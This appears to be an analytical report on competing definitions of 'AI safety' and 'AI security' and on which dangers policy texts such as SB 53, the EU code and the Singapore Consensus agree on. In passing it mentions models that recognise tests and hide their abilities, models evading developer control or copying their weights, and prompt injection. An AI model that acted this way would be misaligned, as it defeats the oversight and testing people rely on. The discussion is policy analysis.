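Fearnley and Habli use the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of "concept creep" to explain how "safety" came to cover so much. Haslam argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant a child repeatedly and deliberately picking on someone weaker. The word then widened horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single incident or an unintended slight.

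Fearnley and Habli measure how far the meaning of "safety" has moved from a common definition in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. A hiring program that marks down applicants because of their race doesn't cause harm in this sense, so calling it unsafe widens the term horizontally, to a new kind of harm. They say that including existential risk also widens the term horizontally. The term has widened vertically, to milder harms, in the case of mental health. Engineers already counted trauma as a harm, but researchers now also ask whether a chatbot leaves its users anxious or in a low mood.

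They think AI itself is a large part of the cause. A nuclear power station is a mostly closed system with well-understood ways of failing. A chatbot can talk to millions of people about anything and adapt what it says to each of them, so it can do kinds of harm that older machines couldn't.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether broadening the meaning of "safety" is progress or decline. It encourages people to look for more kinds of harm, and it may improve safety cases, because developers have to specify which harms they mean. But it has also caused conflict among researchers and made it less clear whether a problem such as biased hiring belongs to safety or to ethics. They warn that the term will mean nothing in practice if it covers everything, but that keeping its old limits will leave out real harm.

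Whether a term's meaning has expanded depends on which earlier meaning one starts from. Existential risk is a late addition to the safety engineer's definition. But Lin and colleagues trace "AI safety" to discussions of superhuman machines in the mid-2000s, and by that history biased hiring programs are the later addition.

How the term "AI security" seems to have widened depends on where one starts. For someone who starts from the spam filters of 2004, it has widened horizontally, to new kinds of problems such as stolen weights, disobedient agents and rivalry between states, and vertically, to less serious ones such as jailbreaks that produce only a rude joke. A defence official who starts from national security would see the term spreading from wars to chatbots.

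### The case for a broad definition

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Harm from AI crosses the boundaries between disciplines.
2. Work that a definition leaves out loses money and attention.
3. New systems cause harms that nobody listed in advance.

Therefore "AI security" should cover serious threats involving AI of whatever kind, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

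Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a good example of harm that crosses boundaries. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. A researcher who studies only one may miss a remedy for the other.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their definition of AI safety by asking which definition would be best to have. They think it should explain what existing safety research has in common and help to reduce harm. To judge which definition would reduce harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they should prevent, the second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some good projects in advance. The first community would still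 prioritize work on catastrophes if that work prevents the most harm, but it wouldn't do so automatically.

The comparison proves less than it seems to, because it rests on the stipulation that the unrestricted community chooses its projects by merit. If two communities have equally good judgement, the one with more options can hardly do worse. Real funders are short of time and make mistakes, so a rule such as "only catastrophes" might stop them from spreading their money too thinly or funding whatever is in the news. A thought experiment can't show whether it would, because that is an empirical question.

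In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a different argument for a broad conception, based on what researchers publish. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers after screening. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and relatively few papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology safe. In their view, tying it to existential risk could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt forecasts of that risk against safety measures in general.

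Their review shows that a lot of ordinary safety research exists, but it can't show how common each kind is. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness, although they discarded those that gave no safety motive. They acknowledge that they also left out the web forums where people worried about extinction often publish, and most papers that had not been peer reviewed. Even a perfect count of how people use a term wouldn't settle how they should use it. Khlaaf starts from the same engineering tradition but wants "safety" to mean something stricter.

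A definition can do the most direct damage through funding decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers research that could help to reduce existential risk from AI. Research on preventing self-driving car crashes, or racial bias in predictions of reoffending, qualifies only as part of "a coherent plan" for using it against existential risk.

Suppose two teams invent the same method for keeping a model reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Both test it on the same self-driving car and report fewer crashes, but only one adds a plan for using the method on far more capable systems. Under the definition as written, only that team would be eligible for funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this sort of gatekeeping because the researchers who write such plans will mostly be those who already worry about catastrophe.

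People who work on AI security could also find the wording awkward. The definition includes research on cybersecurity threats to the "integrity" of advanced AI. Security specialists use that word when they talk about tampering, so someone who protects model weights would have to explain why theft counts. Someone who tests an AI assistant for hospitals would have to explain how patients' records relate to extinction.

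A charity is entitled to support the work it cares about, and stating its priorities in writing helps applicants. A team that one funder turns away can try another. Including a topic in the definition also doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, had bias in its remit from the start but apparently published very little on it. So the premise about money holds best where one funder dominates a field or many funders copy the same definition.

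History supports the premise about new harms. Researchers who studied spam filters in 2004 had no reason to plan for an agent that attacks the computer it runs on. Supporters of a narrow definition can answer that a new danger should get a new name and its own specialists, but that takes time, and until then the danger may be nobody's job. American medical device makers, for example, had a safety process long before regulators made sure it covered hacking.

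The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions do. Khlaaf's argument is about what people can justifiably infer from a test, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini's is about which projects get considered. A funder could invite proposals on every kind of threat and still require each team to say exactly what it tested.

### Choosing a name for its respectability

People also choose names for their effect on outsiders. David Krueger, who was a founding research director at Britain's institute and worries about extinction himself, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people concerned about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. It partly succeeded, but researchers who didn't work on extinction then called themselves AI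 safety researchers too, so others popularised "existential safety" to have a distinct name again.

"AI security" may now serve the same purpose. Britain's institute asks applicants for alignment funding to write about "collective security", and Gekker and colleagues list the containment of malicious agents alongside ordinary cybersecurity. Both choices could lend an unusual concern the standing of an established profession. But the containment work may be called security simply because it borrows its methods from information security.

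Krueger himself gives a different reason for what he calls "some rebranding" as AI security. He says the Trump administration and technology interests had linked "AI safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss it. If he is right, people were abandoning a damaged term, whereas in 2015 they were broadening the meaning of a useful one. But he spends only a sentence on this and names no one who rebranded, and his account of 2015 is one participant's view of other people's motives. Grant applications that relabeled the same work from "safety" to "security" would be better evidence.

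### Could clarity end the dispute?

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes about words can go on indefinitely, even after everyone explains what they mean and even though both sides argue sensibly. He imagined a sport something like skittles with no points, no judges and no end to the season. One team bowls fast, another bowls straight, and another makes the ball swerve. The supporters of each call their own team "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. They can give good reasons, but none that will settle the matter. Gallie thought that "art" and "democracy" worked in a similar way.

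He also saw an obvious objection. Perhaps the fast team is only trying to bowl fast and the straight team to bowl straight. In that case they aren't competing for the same title, and two names would end the argument. Gallie therefore set out five conditions for an essentially contested concept, and added two to distinguish it from a merely confused one. (They are the last two in the table.)

| Condition | "Democracy" | "AI security" |
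|---|---|---|
| The term praises an achievement | Yes | Partly: "secure" is praise, but the name of a field isn't |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes: elections, equal access to office, participation | Yes: protecting data, models, tools and people |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes | Yes |
| It changes with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes | Yes: from spam filters to agents |
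| Each side knows that others contest its use, and defends it | Yes | Sometimes |
| All sides look back to the same original example | Yes: a tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality | No |
| Competition over the term improves the achievement | Gallie is unsure | Doubtful |

Harriet Farlow defends her use of "AI security" against a rival one, as Gallie requires of a contested concept. Many other people use the term in their own way without arguing for it, more out of carelessness than disagreement. For example, Lin and colleagues report that technical and policy circles often treat "AI safety" and "AI security" as interchangeable.

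The lack of a shared example is a bigger obstacle. The hospital tester's work grew out of research on spam filters, the work of the man at the developer grew out of guarding secrets, and the defence official's grew out of protecting the state. Competition over the name doesn't obviously help them either. Gallie's fast bowlers improve because they have to win over people who admire straight bowling, but a developer that guards its weights well and calls that "AI security" doesn't make the hospitals' assistant any harder to trick.

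By Gallie's test, then, "AI security" is mostly a confused term, and clarity could end much of the dispute. Baldwin concluded the same about the word "security" in international relations, where scholars rarely defended their definitions against one another and it wasn't clear that calling a state more secure praised it. He proposed stating whose security is at stake and which of their values need protection and, where it matters, how much security they want, from which threats, by what means, over what period and what they would give up for it. His own definition, "a low probability of damage to acquired values", covers earthquakes as well as invasions, so unlike Lin and colleagues' definition, it doesn't require an attacker.

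Some disagreement would remain after all this. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which people can share because it is vague, from their detailed conceptions of it. Everyone might agree that AI security means protecting what matters from threats that involve AI, and still disagree about whether patients, companies, states or humanity should come first. Baldwin would call that a dispute about policy, and no definition can settle it.

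## Which dangers the field agrees on

People who disagree about whose safety comes first may still worry about the same dangers. How much that overlap matters depends on what they agree about. They can agree that a danger exists, meaning it could happen and would do serious harm. They can agree that it deserves priority, meaning somebody should spend money or accept rules now to prevent it. Or they can agree on how likely it is.

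Suppose the hospitals keep their servers in a basement, and all the managers accept that a flood could ruin the machines. The finance director doesn't consider this a priority and would rather replace an old scanner this year. The head of computing wants to move the servers because she thinks a flood is coming. The chief doctor agrees with her about moving them because it is cheap, though he thinks a flood is very unlikely.

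If a document names a danger, that is evidence that its authors believe the danger exists. If it also requires someone to act, that is evidence that they consider the danger a priority. Only a forecast shows how likely anyone thinks a danger is, and readers can easily mistake a long list of possible dangers for a list of probable ones.

### Four lists of dangers

Four recent texts show how far the field agrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the science for policymakers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research that participants at a conference in Singapore thought most urgent. Neither text is binding.

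The other two can. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs takes on duties and in return gets a way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. SB 53, a California law whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is mandatory for developers of frontier models.

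In the table, "named" means the text treats the danger as something to study or prevent. "Duty" means the text also requires a company to act. "Not listed" means the danger is not in the text's own list of risks or policy areas, although it may come up elsewhere. "Absent" means the danger falls outside SB 53's definitions of both a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident.

| Danger | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Singapore Consensus 2026 | EU code | SB 53 |
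|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named: "Biological and chemical risks" | Named: "Biological and chemical security" | Duty: "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Duty: "expert-level assistance" |
| Cyber attack | Named: "Cyberattacks" | Named: "Cyber misuse risk" | Duty: "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Duty: a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" |
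| Theft of weights | Not listed | Not listed | Duty: "model theft" | Duty: "secure unreleased model weights" |
| Manipulation of deployed systems | Named in passing: "agent-hijacking risks" | Named: "prompt injection" | Duty, for a model's safeguards: "jailbreaking" | Absent |
| Loss of control | Named: "outside of anyone's control" | Named: "Loss of control" | Duty: "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Duty: "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
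| Mass persuasion | Named: "Influence and manipulation" | Not listed | Duty: "targeting large populations" | Absent |
| Bias and discrimination | Outside its scope | Not listed | Lesser duty: "non-discrimination" | Absent |
| Concentration of power | Named in a foreword: "concentration of power" | Not listed | Lesser duty: "concentration of power" | Absent |

The international report lists eight risks. Four involve malicious use: scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two are malfunctions, unreliable systems and loss of control. The other two would result from widespread use. They are lost jobs and damage to people's ability to think and decide for themselves, and hardly anyone would call them "AI security".

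The evidence for these risks is uneven. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues report a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which put it in the top 5% of more than 400 teams. On manipulation, they cite an experiment with 25,982 people in which AI-written text shifted opinions on policy by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for text written by people. AI persuasion is easy to demonstrate in experiments, but there is little sign yet that it works on a mass scale. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classed as AI-generated.

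### The same word for different events

Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear in all four texts, but not always with the same meaning. A criminal who has a chatbot write malicious software is a central concern of the EU code, which covers models that make cyberattacks easier to carry out. SB 53 probably would not cover him, because he directs the model himself and the law's definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. The incident would also have to be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.

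SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report within 15 days, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a developer's weights, the developer would not have to report it to California until somebody got hurt.

The EU code requires each signatory to say which attackers it is defending against. These must include insiders and a non-state group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. RAND's third security level is meant to stop roughly the same attackers. Intelligence services are covered only if the company counts them among "other expected threat actors". Both binding texts therefore require the man's work, although neither names the adversary he worries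 about most.

Singapore's list of priorities serves the hospital tester best because it includes defences against prompt injection. The EU code requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, but it applies to models and not to the systems that other companies build with them, such as her email assistant. It also puts resistance to jailbreaking under "safety mitigations" and keeps "security mitigations" for theft and unauthorised access. Lin and colleagues would call both kinds of mitigation security. The code's drafters chose "risk modelling" over "threat modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

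The EU code imposes a weaker duty for bias and concentration of power. Signatories must consider them, along with many other examples, when they look for further risks. A risk then counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A hiring program that marks down applicants from one neighbourhood would usually fail the first test, since much older software can do the same.

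A list can also omit a danger that no one has denied. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, to complement other assessments of those broader concerns, including the work of a United Nations scientific panel. They left bias out to divide up the work, so its absence indicates something about their priorities but isn't evidence about whether bias exists.

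### Who was in the room

Agreement depends on who is invited to take part. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The United States did not, though many of the writers work at American universities. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the independent writers decided what to publish.

Those writers and their senior advisers are a fairly mixed group. Hinton, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, and Narayanan, who compares AI to electricity and the internet, were both senior advisers. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor was in the writing group. But LeCun and Yampolskiy, who are at opposite extremes on the odds of catastrophe, were in neither group. The text includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

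Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". They break the scenario into three conditions: an AI system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A sceptic can reject any one of these. For example, someone who thinks monitoring will catch a disobedient system doesn't have to claim that no such system will ever exist.

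More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the Singapore conference in May 2026. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so some competitors put their names to the same list. Officials from Britain, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea also contributed, but no American official did. The organisers revised the text over several rounds to capture "points of broad consensus". This process tends to remove whatever the participants couldn't agree on, so readers can't see where they disagreed.

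These two texts are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the report and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Casper and Mindermann worked on the report, and the Singapore text draws its research proposals partly from it. A match between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence of agreement across the field than a match between unconnected groups would be.

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's chapter, which took nine months and several rounds of comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts. The leaders acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules. Signing commits a company to real work, so a signature is better evidence than conference attendance that the company treats these dangers as a priority. But the AI Act imposes obligations on these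 companies anyway, so a company may sign because the code is the easiest way to comply, even if its managers think loss of control is far-fetched.

SB 53 is the text that opponents had the best chance to shape. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes it as a weaker sequel to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and the new bill followed their recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed several definitions and folded a separate category of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They also exempted lawful federal government activity, and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8.

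The EU code covers all eight dangers in some way, but the law that had to get past a legislature and a hostile governor covers only four: weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, stolen weights and loss of control. Two binding texts are too few to establish a pattern, and legislators' choices may not reflect researchers' views.

None of this establishes how likely the dangers are. SB 53 requires only that a risk be "foreseeable and material". Under the EU code, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of every risk they identify, but they can use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. Casper and Mindermann come closest to a forecast, reporting that scientists broadly expect powerful hacking abilities to spread and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

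### What changed in Singapore in a year

The first Singapore text, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), came out in May 2025 after a conference with participants from 11 countries. It sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Research on helping society cope with AI was one subsection in the control area.

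In 2026 that subsection became a fourth area, societal resilience, which also took over the monitoring of AI systems across the wider economy. Casper and Mindermann explain that incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They report that new models had increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They also describe suicides involving chatbots and a sharp rise in sexual images made without consent.

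The examples changed accordingly. The 2025 chapter on risk assessment opened with research into AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy. The 2026 version opens with cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual abuse material and psychological harm. It drops two headings, one on precise, repeatable measurement and one on assessing dangerous capabilities, though it still covers capability testing under a broader heading. A new companion report on managing AI agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

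The language about loss of control also became more urgent. In February 2026 the international report, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause loss of control. By July Casper and Mindermann called behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Some models could tell when they were being tested, so good behaviour in a test became weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

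Both editions include a glossary, but neither has an entry for "safety" or "security". Tegmark and colleagues say in their introduction that safe AI is "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which makes security a part of safety. They add that their definitions only specify how they use the terms, and they don't claim that these are better than anyone else's. More than 100 people could evidently agree on what to study without settling on a name for it.

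### What specialists would pay for

Conference texts rarely rank their priorities. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on "AI reliability and security" from 1 to 5. For importance, respondents said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

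$$\text{promise} = \text{importance} \times \text{tractability}$$

The following table gives the five areas with the highest scores, along with two kinds of conventional security work that came out lower.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
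| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Securing weights and managing keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.63 | 4 |
| Controlling access and hardening interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Respondents rated securing weights and testing for cyber abilities as equally important, but securing weights scored lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much there. A funder with $10 million might reasonably choose the tests and a government with $1 billion might choose the weights, even if both agreed about the danger.

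The ranking is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third, and a 3 would have dropped it to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because too few people had rated them. They also say that every area in their published top 15 averaged at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 averaged below 4 on tractability.

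The choice of respondents matters even more. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, beginning with first authors whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and 53 took part. Respondents rated only the fields they knew, so many were probably judging their own work. Of those who gave their background, 84% were in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy. The threshold for severe harm also put research on bias at a disadvantage, because discrimination rarely causes as many as 100 deaths.

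How much respondents disagreed about each area is more informative than the exact order of the areas. The five areas with the least disagreement all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection. Respondents disagreed most about building safety mechanisms, and three of the ten most disputed areas concerned hardware and infrastructure security. Specialists seem to agree more on how to tell whether a model is dangerous than on what to do if it is.

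### Missing knowledge and missing effort

A danger can go unaddressed even when everyone ranks it first, either because nobody knows what to do or because the people who know don't do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-led review, covers the literature on five stages of managing risk, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems into three kinds. Some persist because scientists haven't reached a consensus. Others involve a clash between new practices for AI and established risk management. The rest persist because organisations don't carry out what everyone appears to accept.

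The clash with established practice can start with the definition of "risk". Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a developer buys insurance against lawsuits over a faulty medical chatbot, it addresses a risk to its objectives but leaves patients in the same danger. Ziosi and colleagues therefore count only measures that reduce harm.

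The review is about procedures and doesn't rank dangers, but its categories help explain why some dangers people agree on are still unsolved. Preventing sexual images of children is mostly a problem of implementation. Casper and Mindermann call the science "comparatively mature" and say that common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove are missing. Companies using existing filters would do more good there than more research papers. Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many other recent incidents.

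Prompt injection is more a problem of missing knowledge than of missing discipline, since nobody can yet secure an AI agent completely. The same is true of loss of control, because researchers don't agree on how to test a model that can tell when it is being tested. Theft of model weights involves both problems. Keeping laptops away from the weights takes only discipline, but stopping the most capable intelligence services may require technology that nobody has built.

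Ziosi and colleagues warn that their list isn't exhaustive, and that if it has few open problems in an area, that may be because nobody understands the area well enough to describe them. Some of the problems they list are productive disagreements that may never need to be resolved. The review's 29 authors include Casper, so it isn't independent of the Singapore text either.

### Where the groups divide

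The field agrees most widely on the dangers of chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. All four texts name them, both binding texts impose duties related to them, and tests for both rank near the top of the survey. People can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a pathogen whether they expect an AI takeover or find the idea absurd. There is also broad agreement that companies must prevent the theft of model weights, although the research texts don't list it as a separate danger.

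The field disagrees about both loss of control and bias, but for different reasons. All four texts name loss of control, and the dispute is over whether it is likely enough to deserve much funding. Hardly anyone doubts that biased systems are common, so arguing about probabilities won't settle the dispute over bias, which is about who should handle it. Many people would leave it to someone else, as Britain's institute did when it dropped the subject.

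The texts only partly agree on mass persuasion, which carries a full duty in Europe but is missing from California's definitions. The four texts give little support to treating concentration of power as a danger, and the groups may want opposite remedies for it. A national-security official who wants his own country to stay ahead favours one kind of concentration. People who fear a government with too much power over AI would get little help from SB 53, which exempts the federal government's lawful activity.

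### The same measures for different reasons

People who disagree about long-term risk still support some of the same measures, such as guarding model weights. Someone working at a developer wants to prevent spies from stealing the weights, and someone who fears loss of control wants to prevent the model from copying itself to another computer. The EU code covers both threats, since its definition of an insider threat includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees. Limiting how fast data can leave the building makes both harder.

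Societal resilience also appeals to both sides. Kapoor and colleagues want to make it the central defence because they expect AI's effects to depend on how institutions respond. Someone who expects an AI takeover may support resilience as a backup, in case a smaller disaster comes first. The two sides could jointly fund a faster way to repair hospital software without discussing extinction.

People with very different expectations about AI can agree to duties that apply only if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Under the EU code, a developer must divide each of the main risks into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its own model hasn't reached, and say what protection it would add at each tier. Suppose one tier would require a developer to spend €200 million on protection. A sceptic who sees a 1% chance of any model reaching that tier can sign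 because they expect the promise to cost only €2 million. A worried colleague who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost €120 million, but can also sign because they think the protection is worth more than that.

This arrangement depends on tests that both trust. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, the worried colleague will want the protection before the model officially reaches the tier, and the sceptic will see that as breaking the deal. The developer also has to pay for the testing now, whoever turns out to be right.

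Agreement is harder when a measure has a serious drawback that only one side thinks is worth accepting. Publishing model weights is the clearest case. Bengio and colleagues note that it helps researchers and companies with few resources, but that nobody can recall the weights after release. Because the weights give power to whoever has them, someone who fears an engineered pandemic may want the most capable models kept private, while someone who fears that a few companies will control AI may want them published.

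## Ways to reach a shared definition

People can agree to guard model weights and test for bioweapons without agreeing on what to call the work. Anyone who wants a shared definition of "AI security" therefore has to explain how the groups would reach one and why it would be worth their time. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed a plan and estimated its value.

### A plan for clearer terms

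The agenda by Gekker and colleagues lists clearer language as one of 18 priorities. Their main proposal for achieving it is a Wikipedia-like glossary that editors would revise as usage changes. The entry for "AI security" would give several definitions without having to choose among them, explain who uses each one and where, and warn about common confusions. Other terms need similar entries. "Control", for example, can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a particular set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence.

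Gekker and colleagues propose surveys of how researchers, officials and practitioners use key terms now, and workshops where people from different communities would write down where they agree and disagree. They also recommend checking existing laws for ambiguous terms, writing guides for journalists and policymakers, and testing whether the new definitions improve people's understanding.

In a simple version of such a test, 200 hospital managers could read a supplier's claim that it has "tested the AI security" of an email assistant, with half of them reading the glossary entry first. The researchers would then ask whether the supplier has checked for hidden instructions in emails and whether it has protected its model weights. The right answer to both questions is that the managers can't tell from the claim. If 30% of those who didn't read the entry answer correctly, and only 35% of those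 who did, the entry needs rewriting, even if many experts approved it.

The workshops would bring together people from machine-learning security, AI safety, alignment, trustworthy AI and AI ethics. Cybersecurity practitioners and national-security officials aren't on that list, although they have done a lot to widen the label's meaning. The surveys would reach some of them, but answering a survey about a definition rarely leads people to adopt it.

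Gekker and colleagues also warn that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences in approach. If a committee had defined "AI security" in 2015, its definition would probably have focused on inputs that fool classifiers. A funder who followed that definition today might turn down research on agents that attack the computers they run on.

### What experts thought it was worth

Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance at a workshop, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and averaged them. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the projects already under way. With $I$ for average importance, $E$ for average effort and $N$ for the number of existing projects,

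$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{I}{E \times (N+1)}$$

Dividing by $N+1$ splits the credit equally between a new group and the $N$ groups already working on a problem. If three groups are already working on it, a fourth gets a quarter of the value. "Effort" includes coordination and difficulty as well as money.

Gekker and colleagues don't publish the effort ratings or the counts of existing projects, but dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the two combined:

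| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | $E \times (N+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | about 4 |
| Clearer terminology | 15.20 | 0.51 | about 30 |
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |

Deterrence scored three times as high as terminology on importance, but the denominator of its cost-effectiveness score is almost nine times as large, so it is about a third as cost-effective. The hub scored lowest on importance but highest on cost-effectiveness, because it would be easy to build or because few people are building one. Terminology ranked tenth of all the projects on cost-effectiveness. The published list ranks it ninth because a higher-scoring project on auditing AI companies is left out.

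These scores depend heavily on individual raters. Only one set of ratings fits the published average and spread for terminology: ten people rated it, and they gave one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. That makes

$$\frac{100 + 5 \times 10 + 2 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{10} = 15.2$$

The single 5 accounts for ten of the 15.2 points. If that person had given a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21. The hub's scores depend even more on one rating, a 5 from one of the twelve people who rated it. If that person had given a 4, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75, and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33 instead of 2.29, which is below terminology's actual score.

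Gekker and colleagues found their experts mostly through professional networks, and acknowledge that this may have biased the sample. Of the about 20 people invited to rate effort, seven did. The count of existing projects also misses anything companies or governments keep private. Staff of Irregular, which sells security testing, helped design the workshop. But the company stands to gain less from clearer terminology than from the project to write red-teaming specifications, which came second in the published list.

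The unconverted ratings are probably the best guide to what the experts thought. Terminology averaged 3.5 out of 5, so they saw it as useful, but few would put it first.

### A definition fixed by a standards body

The most obvious way to get a shared definition is to have a standards body write one. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a committee of national delegations drafts a text, circulates it for objections and votes. The text passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

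Adopting one official definition works well when many people need to use the same wording in a law or contract. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on a definition of "AI system" in 2019 and revised it in 2023, and the EU used a very similar one in its AI Act. A company that sells software in both Paris and Warsaw can therefore check one definition to see whether the Act covers its product.

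Standards bodies have defined security in several different ways. ISO's long-standing definition of information security is the preservation of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. It doesn't mention AI or attackers. NIST's 2023 framework for AI risk treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, as Qi and colleagues point out. It refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security. It describes an AI system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

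ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, took a third approach in 2019 when it set up a group on securing AI. It gave the group three jobs: protecting AI from attack, countering attacks that use AI, and using AI to improve defences. NIST later made much the same division, into Secure, Defend and Thwart.

Suppose the hospitals' email assistant sends one patient's records to another patient by mistake, with no attacker involved. Under ISO's definition, this is a failure of information security because the records are no longer confidential. NIST's wording probably covers it too, since someone without permission has seen the records. Lin and colleagues, who require an intentional attack, would call it a safety problem. ETSI's three jobs describe a programme of work, so they don't establish whether this is a security failure. A committee that wanted a single definition would first have to decide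 whether to define a property of a system or the scope of a field.

Companies publish their own frameworks rather than wait for the committees. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" inconsistently and that organisations face a fragmented set of frameworks, and it responds by adding another. A table in the report compares Cisco's framework with four alternatives on seven criteria. Cisco gives its own framework a "yes" on all seven and none of the alternatives more than one. Cisco chose the criteria, so the table mostly shows that Cisco built what it thought was missing.

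According to the same Cisco document, NIST more modestly states that its terms and definitions for attacks on machine learning aren't meant to be exhaustive. That is sensible in a field that changes so quickly. A committee that started work in late 2023 would be publishing about now, and few organisations had given an AI agent access to their email when it started.

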